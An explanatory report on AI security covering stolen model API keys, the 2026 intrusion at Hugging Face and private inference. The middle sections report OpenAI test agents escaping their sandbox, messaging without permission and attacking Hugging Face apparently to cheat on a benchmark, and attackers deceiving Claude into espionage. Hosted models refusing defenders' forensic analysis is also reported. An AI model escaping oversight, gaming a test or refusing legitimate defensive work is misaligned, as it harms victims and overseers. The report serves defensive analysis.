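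LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, handles more than 100 models. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew the program well enough to read its master key from memory. On decoy installations with LiteLLM's default key, the attackers also asked the model for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the key, use the access or move on.

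The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026 began when a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. LiteLLM's automated system downloaded the altered version without checking its digital identifier. The malicious program gained administrator rights and installed software that stole credentials, including AI, cloud and remote-login keys. Two security firms counted credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026).

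Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said some of those credentials still worked almost five months later, even though affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced them all. A company can't easily replace every key if it doesn't know where they all are. Different criminals may also try the same stolen key at different times. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that tokens stolen in May, in other thefts by TeamPCP, were reused weeks later, probably by different groups.

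### How long each protection leaves the thief

Judging by the timing of the two Bedrock thefts, a protection that takes effect within half an hour could prevent even the first test, while one that takes three days would still prevent the heavy use.

| Protection | How long the thief can use the key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network limit, so the key works only from approved addresses | Not at all from other addresses | An intruder may send requests from inside the platform |
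| Credential that expires after an hour | Up to an hour | An intruder who is still inside can take a new one |
| Automatic revocation when the platform reports a theft | Until the platform notices the theft and reports it | Customers' applications stop until they get new keys |
| Spending cap | Until the money runs out | The owner's application stops too |
| Usage alert | Until somebody reads it and cancels the key | Small tests don't trigger it |

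Limiting which IP addresses could use the keys would have blocked the first test of both Bedrock keys, because the test came from a residential IP address and the owners' traffic came from the platform. But if many of the platform's customers share the same IP addresses, a thief could get around the limit by opening an account on the platform and using the stolen key from there.

If the credentials had expired after an hour, the thief could have run the first test but could not have used them heavily days later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all publish guidance on time-limited keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. However, the application has to prove its identity each time it requests a new credential. If it does so with a permanent password stored on the same platform, the thief can steal that password instead.

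Only the provider that issued a key can revoke it. OpenCode told affected users the day after its breach to replace their keys, and it contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Revocation would be faster if the platform could send the provider a list of stolen keys to revoke immediately. That could shut down thousands of applications at once, possibly because of a false alarm, so the provider might begin by blocking only requests from new addresses.

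A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. In the Jet Night case, the charges averaged about $2,000 a minute, so a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the thief in about half a minute. It would also have stopped the owner's applications for the rest of the day. Separate keys with separate caps reduce this problem, because a theft from the insurer's test project would leave its claims assistant running. Unit 42 attributes large losses partly to accounts that can grow without limit by default.

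A spending cap has to be set where an intruder can't raise it. Some intruders with broad rights in a cloud account have created more keys, switched on new AI services and signed the victim up for pay-as-you-go plans. An intruder with those rights may be able to raise a cap too. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder watched the victim's billing page to follow the growing cost.

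Alerts about high spending are useful but often late. In a case from May 2026 that CrowdStrike investigated, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed the traffic (Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). Nobody can read an alert and cancel a key that quickly. For key A, an alert about an unfamiliar address would have been better, since it could have warned the owner four days before the heavy use.

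Most companies should probably set a cap first, because it works however the thief got the key. Network limits and short-lived credentials can prevent more theft, but they depend on what the platform and the provider support.

### Who pays the bill

The owner of a stolen key is charged for its use and then has to ask for a refund. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunds under their fraud policies. OpenAI and SpaceXAI reviewed claims case by case, and Anthropic was still discussing the matter when Railway published its report. OpenRouter kept to the no-refund rule in its terms. As a reseller, it may have to pay the model companies for the stolen usage. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not refund.

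Customers can't rely on a promise of compensation from every platform. Zeabur announced that it was closing because of its October breach, and a company that is shutting down may have little money to pay them.

There is a good case for making providers bear more of the cost of stolen usage. They can see a sudden change in usage before the customer sees a bill, and they can refuse the requests. If they keep the money from stolen usage, they have less reason to act. But if every customer were certain of a full refund, some would take less care of their keys. A provider could reasonably refund customers who had set a usage cap and reported the theft promptly, as long as the cap it offered blocks requests once it is reached.

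### What stolen access hides from a provider

Providers look for misuse partly by account, and may check who the customer is, which country the requests come from and how the account has been used before. A banned buyer who uses the insurer's stolen key appears to the provider to be the insurer. People in Russia, Iran and China have used such proxies to get around national bans on ChatGPT, according to Dark Reading.

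The provider can still read each prompt and refuse a dangerous one. It has more trouble spotting a pattern across requests, because the reseller can spread one buyer's prompts over dozens of stolen accounts and mix them with the owners' normal traffic. If the provider suspends an account, the owner loses the service while the buyer moves to another key. Some proxies keep no record of prompts, so investigators who seized one might not learn who had sent what.

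This would suit a company that wanted to distil a model without being identified. Railway believes its attackers meant to sell keys for that purpose, and OpenCode and CommandCode also blamed distillation. The public evidence for distillation is thin. About three quarters of the successful calls on key A went to Anthropic's Opus models. A distiller might well choose those models, but so might ordinary subscribers who wanted a strong model at a low price.

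## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, with AI on both sides

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Several of the platforms breached that October also reported what looked like swarms of AI agents, but the investigations of the July intrusion are much more detailed. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability and did not know that they had left the test. Hugging Face used language models to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened, but the hosted models it tried first refused to help.

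### From a dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. Like the models in Wiz's tests, the dataset could run code on the platform that processed it, in this case on a worker, one of the machines that prepare datasets for use. From there the agents took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and clusters, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend.

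SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the intrusion used known techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new. Once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed credentials, so familiar remedies such as narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly still apply.

The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models. The only customer-facing data they compromised was in five datasets with solutions to two tests of hacking ability, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The small loss reflects the agents' goal more than the limits of their access, since they had also collected credentials for databases, code and internal messages, which an ordinary thief would have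 used or sold.

### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face at first suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability on ExploitGym, a test in which models find and exploit software flaws. The agents left the test environment and reached the internet, although nobody had told them to. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had inferred it might host the test's solutions and were trying to cheat.

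OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part.

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The 700 agents were therefore mostly copies of one model, running at the same time.

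The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, so the count is well supported for that week. But OpenAI chose the dates (Fortune, 2026), and the agreement excluded the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation.

### How language models helped the defence

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. For example, it may be routine for a worker to read a credential or for somebody to log in to another cluster. But if somebody logs in to that cluster with the same credential two minutes after the worker read it, the two events together suggest an intruder. Hugging Face says it detected the attack by connecting signals in this way.

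OpenAI's timeline shows the agents running code at Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, and they had spread through the clusters by Sunday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes, on any day of the week.

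AI made a clearer difference to the investigation afterwards. Hugging Face had a log of 17,600 events, in which the successful attempts were hard to find among thousands of failed ones. At one minute per event, one analyst would have needed 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read it. Hugging Face instead had AI agents read the whole log, build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

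The disclosure doesn't give the number of mistakes the agents made. The most serious mistake would be missing a stolen credential, because the intruder could use it to return. Hugging Face reduced that risk by also starting to replace credentials that the analysis had not identified as stolen.

### The models that refused

To get this analysis, Hugging Face had to give a model the attacker's commands and exploit code. The company first sent them to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune identified the models as Anthropic's. According to noze, they were Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

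Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack log, which can contain working passwords, inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a company with its own GPUs and people who know how to use them. An insurer with neither would probably have to rely on a security firm. The insurer could also rent an open-weight model from an inference provider. That model might refuse fewer requests, but the log would still leave the company.

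Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because spies had already used Claude to break into companies.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

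The operators chose each target, and their software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a customer's defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, such as approving the use of an exploit. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Even at 10 minutes of attention per hour of Claude's work, one operator could supervise about six targets at once.

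The group got into only a "handful" of its targets. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company traced the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Accounts it had not yet connected to the group could presumably keep working during that time.

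Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which other companies could have searched for in their own records. The report also doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't check the account with them. The figure of 80% to 90% is especially uncertain. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation, and the result depends on how much weight one gives to choosing a target compared with running a thousand scans.

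Anthropic also argues that the speed of the attack proves that Claude was working autonomously, but the group used ordinary scanning tools, which can send many requests a second without AI. Anthropic also overstated the speed at first. The day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

These objections weaken the percentage more than the general finding. Agents worked out how to move through Hugging Face's systems without a human operator. The victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of the intrusion. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse also gives indicators of compromise for several groups, which partly answers the earlier criticism.

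| | GTG-1002, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Human operators | The agents |
| Main model | Claude, through Anthropic's service | An unreleased OpenAI research model |
| Safeguards | Active, but the operators deceived the model | Reduced for the test |
| Known break-ins | A handful of about 30 targets | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Who detected the attack first | The provider | The victim |

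### Telling a defender from an attacker

A defender and an attacker may send a model exactly the same exploit code and ask how it works. The provider can't reliably tell them apart by their stated purpose, since GTG-1002's operators gave the same explanation that an honest security tester would give. Accepting such explanations helps some attackers, but refusing all such requests leaves companies like Hugging Face without the model's help in the middle of an incident.

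Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from GTG-1002, work similar to what Claude later refused to do for Hugging Face. The company knew who its investigators were and what they were doing. Vetted-access schemes are meant to extend that kind of trust to outsiders by checking customers in advance, so that the provider doesn't have to judge each request by its wording alone.

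OpenAI launched its scheme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and expanded it in August. Approved defenders can use one of two tiers, as Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help develop exploits. Anthropic has a comparable scheme, Project Glasswing, for its Mythos model, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026).

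Many organisations would get Daybreak's help through a security company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that the new partners include 16 major vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that only the approved partner can use the model and that its customers receive the results. Depending on the work, OpenAI may require identity checks, a defined scope for testing, logging and human supervision.

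These conditions make abuse harder, but they take time to arrange. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. Anthropic investigated a separate case in which intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. A defender who applies for access after noticing an attack that fast will probably be too late.

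Small organisations may also struggle to qualify. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it still decides whom to approve. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources (Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). The subsidy lowers the price, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may still find it hard to prove that they are a legitimate defender. Sending small customers to security companies, such as Daybreak partners CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, avoids this problem but increases dependence on a few suppliers.

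Approved accounts will also attract thieves, because they carry a trusted name and get fewer refusals. Anthropic describes a criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group didn't reach the model, but it stole one AI vendor's access keys.

Forensic work may be safer to permit than testing live systems. A provider could let a vetted customer submit logs and exploit code to a model that has no tools for connecting to other computers. Someone who stole the account could still learn from the model's answers, but could not use the model to carry out an attack directly. This kind of access would have covered most of what Hugging Face needed.

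### What a provider can see

Anthropic could see GTG-1002's work against all 30 or so of the organisations it attacked, while each organisation could see only what happened on its own network. Anthropic could therefore warn those that had noticed nothing. CrowdStrike gets the same advantage by pooling its customers' data, but an AI provider can watch the attacker's side of an intrusion.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, according to its Frontier Red Team. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Monitoring therefore catches many people, but the share of attackers it catches is unknown because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

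A provider can see only the activity on its own service. Anthropic describes an attacker in spring 2026 who had agents compare findings from several companies' models, so no single provider would have had the whole record. For a month, the same attacker used only stolen keys.

OpenAI ran both the models and the machines at the start of the Hugging Face attack and could have read the agents' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied its reasoning monitors to these tests. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

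Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use attacks that the developers had not studied. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false.

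All these methods require the provider to read what customers send, or at least to have software read it. They therefore conflict with protections meant to keep prompts from the provider.

### When attackers run their own models

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has no account for a provider to ban. No outside company checks the requests or keeps a record of them, so defenders have to rely on the victim's records and on whatever the companies that carry the attacker's traffic can see. People with the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Attack software is easy to find too, and Anthropic says public programs such as PentAGI reproduce much of the system that GTG-1002 built.

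How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. GTG-1002 chose Claude even though Anthropic could monitor its activity, which suggests the group found Claude more useful than the open-weight models of 2025. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic would not have seen a group that chose an open-weight model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of the Hugging Face agents soon.

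If that happens, refusals by hosted models will stop fewer attackers but still block defenders. Providers would then have a stronger case for allowing forensic work. Restricting open-weight models instead would make it harder for attackers to avoid monitoring, but it could have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used when the hosted ones refused. It would also do little about copies people have already downloaded.

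Hosted services would still appeal to attackers, because running hundreds of agents at once takes a lot of computing power. A group with its own copy of a model has to buy, rent or steal GPUs to run it. With stolen access keys, it can use a provider's machines instead, but the provider might notice.

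## Keeping prompts from the provider: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The monitoring that exposed GTG-1002 works only if the provider can read its customers' prompts. Many providers also store them, so a court, a thief or a careless employee can expose them. Apple runs the larger AI models behind some iPhone and Mac features on Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It designed PCC so that even its own staff can't read a prompt and no copy remains after the answer is sent.

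### How stored chats reach other people

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", regardless of its users' choices, according to OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025). The order overrode OpenAI's normal practice of erasing deleted chats and API logs within 30 days.

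OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it still held some data from April to September. The period probably starts in April because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in the 30 days before the order. If the insurer had sent 1,000 requests a day through the API, OpenAI's logs would normally have held about 30,000 of them, but by late September they would have held about 166,000.

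The publishers also asked for logs of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only those that involved the publishers' works, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld this on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was at most 0.2% of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI kept. Stein accepted that users were protected enough by the smaller number, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the evidence.

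The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so OpenAI would probably have had them even without the preservation order. The table shows how much depended on which service a customer used.

| OpenAI service | Normal retention | Covered by the 2025 preservation order | In the 20 million logs |
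|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Set by the customer, then up to 30 days | No | No |
| API | 30 days for logs | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | None | No | No |

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers later accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and asked for sanctions. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). A court also made Anthropic produce 5 million conversations in a case brought by music publishers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI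 Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

On 2 August 2026, researchers found that anyone on the internet could access the cloud storage of 302.ai, a Hong Kong-based service that offers many companies' models through one account. The storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Some logs contained home addresses and birth dates. Others came from a business customer's support chatbot, so they exposed people who may never have heard of 302.ai.

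The researchers told 302.ai about the open storage on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the files, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has said how long the storage had been open, as TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* points out.

### What customers take on trust

Providers offer several kinds of privacy terms, which are easy to confuse. A retention period limits how long the provider keeps a prompt. A training opt-out stops the provider from using the prompt to improve its models, but the prompt may stay in a log. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and lets consumers opt out, but it offers zero retention only to some API customers.

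Zero retention protected those customers in the Times case because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. But customers can't check whether a provider keeps its promise not to retain their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a server that directs traffic could record thousands of requests while staff were fixing a fault, without anyone outside noticing.

Storage terms also don't settle who may read a prompt in the meantime. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users have no technical means of checking this allegation.

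A contract also covers only the company that signed it. If a 302.ai customer sent a prompt to a model whose maker stored nothing, 302.ai could still keep its own copy.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Because a language model can only work on readable text, Apple lets the server decrypt the prompt and tries to prevent anything on the server from copying it. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) originally ran only on servers that Apple built with its own chips. A request goes through five steps.

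1. The phone asks PCC for available servers. It sends a one-time credential, which shows that the phone may use the service but not whose phone it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
2. PCC returns a short list of servers. Each has a certificate for its hardware and an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The attestation identifies the software by its measurements, which are digital fingerprints calculated from the code.
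3. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in a public log of PCC software. It rejects any server that fails either check.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the servers it has accepted can decrypt it. The machines that pass the request along can't read it.
5. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

If an Apple engineer added code that saved prompts, the software's measurements would change, and phones would not send prompts to servers running it until Apple entered the new version in the log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.

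Apple also left out the tools that staff normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. Only predefined kinds of logs and statistics can leave the machine. The server encrypts its disk with a new random key after each restart, which makes any data left from before the restart unreadable.

Encrypting each request for only a few servers limits what an intruder can read. In a hypothetical PCC with 1,000 servers, where phones encrypt each request for ten of them, an intruder who controlled one server could decrypt at most 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose. But if someone sent 200 requests, the intruder would have an 87% chance of being able to decrypt at least one. The method is therefore better at preventing attacks on a chosen person than at preventing every leak.

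A court order like the one against OpenAI would have much less effect on PCC, because there are no old prompts to hand over. A court could try to make Apple start saving prompts, but Apple would have to put new software in the public log first.

### What an iPhone user still has to trust

Apple publishes the compiled software, the form that a computer runs, but only part of the source code that programmers wrote. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can't rebuild the same files from source, and that the compiled programs lack the labels that would help someone understand them. Researchers can confirm that a server runs the published program, but they may need months to work out everything the program does.

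People outside Apple may also get the program late. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software update comes out, if that is sooner. A phone can accept a version as soon as it is in the log, so it may send prompts to software that nobody outside Apple has examined. If that software secretly saved prompts, the log would preserve evidence of this but would not prevent the first leaks.

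The user also depends on Apple for the security chip, the server's certificate and the program on the phone that checks them. An outside observer monitors the checks on new servers, but a faulty or malicious iPhone update could make the phone skip its own checks. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the published source code includes the phone's checking program. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws. Dittmar and colleagues say they were the first to reverse-engineer PCC's software on the phone, about two years after Apple announced the system, so independent checking has been slow.

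*PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the design "exceptional" and says it goes further than most other cloud AI services. That seems fair. Users still have to trust Apple, but the design makes many kinds of cheating more likely to leave evidence. PCC's encryption doesn't by itself hide the timing and size of network packets.

PCC also makes it harder to detect misuse. If an attacker used a general-purpose model on a system like PCC and split a break-in into separate requests, as GTG-1002 did, the provider would have no history with which to connect them. The server could automatically check each prompt and report only the result, but attackers could study the published software for ways around the check. Misuse is less of a concern for Apple, whose features have narrower uses than an open API.

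### Confidential GPUs and Apple's move to Google Cloud

Other companies can build similar services from standard parts. Intel and AMD sell processors that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory stays encrypted so that the cloud company's own software can't read it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the chips that run the model. In the Hopper tests that Zhou and colleagues cite, the protection slowed processing by less than 7%, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way between the processor and the GPU. Speed is therefore not a good reason to refuse this protection, although a provider may have to replace older hardware and redesign its software.

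In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's machines, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it still controls the software and that its devices will accept only versions it has approved. For parts that could leak user data if somebody tampered with them, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple also records every Google machine in the system in a ledger that can't be altered unnoticed.

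Apple said it would phase in these protections during a preview over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple's own servers remain in use.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips. Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and in 2024 it began testing a speech-to-text service on them. In Microsoft's design, a separate key service checks each server and gives the key for decrypting requests only to servers that pass. Businesses can build on Microsoft's machines, whereas PCC serves only Apple's own features and has no API for other companies.

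In two attacks published in autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to such machines got around their protections. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to bypass the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 on servers with newer memory. Their encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same coded text, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and eventually recover the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA GPUs that rely on those processors.

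Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That is consistent with their documentation, but the company that runs a hosted service, or its landlord, usually has physical access. The attack is hard to carry out unnoticed in a large data centre with guards and cameras. It would be much easier for a small inference provider that owned its machines and wanted to read its customers' prompts.

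To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, seals the servers and fits a tamper switch. On Google's machines, the ledger could help, because a key stolen from a server bought elsewhere should not match any machine listed in it. The ledger wouldn't stop an attack on a listed machine. Requiring two companies' security hardware helps only if an attacker can't defeat both in the same way.

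### Checking which model answered

Besides protecting privacy, attestation can help users check whether the provider runs the model it advertises. In the mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published Llama weights, the researchers had to rely on statistics. They tested whether each endpoint's answers differed from those of their own copy of the model by more than chance would explain.

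Zhou and colleagues report that the method detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. It would therefore miss a typical alteration about one time in four. For a private model, a customer can only compare today's answers with earlier ones.

With attestation, the server could include a fingerprint of the weights in its signed statement. For an open-weight model, the customer could calculate a fingerprint from the public file and compare the two. If the provider had rounded the weights to save memory, the fingerprints wouldn't match, so the provider would have to disclose the change. For a private model, a matching fingerprint would show only that the provider hadn't changed the file. PCC already gives its model files the same protection against tampering as its code.

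The customer's software would also need to confirm that its request reached the attested server. Otherwise the provider could have one server attested and answer from another. PCC prevents this by encrypting the prompt for the attested server. If the attested software also counted the tokens, the customer could check the bill. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify the model or the token count.

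### Computing on data the server can't read

Cryptography could protect a prompt without relying on secure hardware. In multi-party computation, several computers each work on a piece of the data that reveals nothing by itself. For example, the number 7 could be split into 12, −9 and 4, held by three different companies. Each company can double its own piece, and the results (24, −18 and 8) add up to 14, which is twice 7. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the companies to exchange messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of multiplications. Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the data doesn't have to be split, but each calculation takes far longer than usual.

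PUMA, which splits the work among three parties, was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way. It took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. It is secure only if all three parties follow its rules. BumbleBee, published in 2025, ran a model of the same size with two parties, but Zhou and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use. Only two of the eight systems they assessed had handled a model this large.

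*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called Talaria. The customer's prompt stays in a confidential virtual machine, and an ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplication on disguised numbers. For example, one step of the model might multiply the secret values 5 and 3 by the weights 2 and 1 to get 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13.

1. Before any prompts arrive, the protected machine sends the GPU a public pattern, (1, 1). The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns 3.
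2. For this prompt, the protected machine picks a secret number, 7, and multiplies the pattern by it to get a mask of (7, 7). It adds the mask to the secret values and sends (12, 10) to the GPU.
3. The GPU calculates 12 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 34 and returns the result.
4. The protected machine subtracts the mask's contribution, 7 × 3 = 21, and gets 13.

The GPU never receives 5 or 3, and the protected machine never receives the separate weights. In Huang and colleagues' tests, attacks that had recovered more than 97.5% of tokens from undisguised data recovered an average of 1.34% with Talaria, and the model's answers didn't change.

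The example also shows a possible weakness. Both secret values got the same mask, so the GPU's owner can subtract 10 from 12 and learn that the originals differed by 2. Talaria uses much longer lists of numbers, but its main equations also build every mask from a public set of patterns, with fewer patterns than the list has numbers. Someone who knows those patterns can calculate some combinations of the secret values despite the mask. Adding patterns would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. The attacks tested failed, but one designed around this structure might still work. Talaria's protection also depends on the provider following the procedure, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the protected machine.

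### What a customer can do alone

All ten cryptographic or hardware protections in the review by Zhou and colleagues need the provider's help, so the insurer can ask for attestation but can't add it if the provider doesn't offer it. Large customers may be able to require it by contract, but smaller ones have to choose from the services already on offer.

The review lists 20 defences against the provider, six of which customers can use on their own. One is the statistical test of the model, and the other five change or hold back parts of the prompt. For example, the insurer's application could replace a claimant's name with "Person A" before sending the prompt, then restore the name in the answer. This works better for names and policy numbers than for events, since a report of a fire at a village's only bakery still identifies the owner. Removing more detail protects the claimant better but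 makes the answer less useful.

An insurer can do without a provider by self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face did this when it analysed its attack log with GLM-5.2. An insurer that self-hosts knows which weights it loaded and decides how long to keep the logs. A court can still demand the logs, but the insurer will know about the demand and can contest it.

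The cost per request depends mostly on how heavily the machines are used. To take round figures, suppose a large model needs eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, and an inference provider offers the same model for $1 per million tokens. The GPUs would cost about $175,000 a year, whether or not anyone used them. At 6,000 tokens per request, the insurer would need about 80,000 requests a day to match the provider's price, before paying staff to maintain the system. A smaller model could cut the cost sharply if it were good enough for the work.

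Renting the GPUs also gives an outside company access to the machines again. To guard against this, the insurer could rent confidential GPUs and check their attestation itself. This is probably the best option for a company with skilled staff and very sensitive data, because it can use strong hardware protection without waiting for a model provider to offer it.

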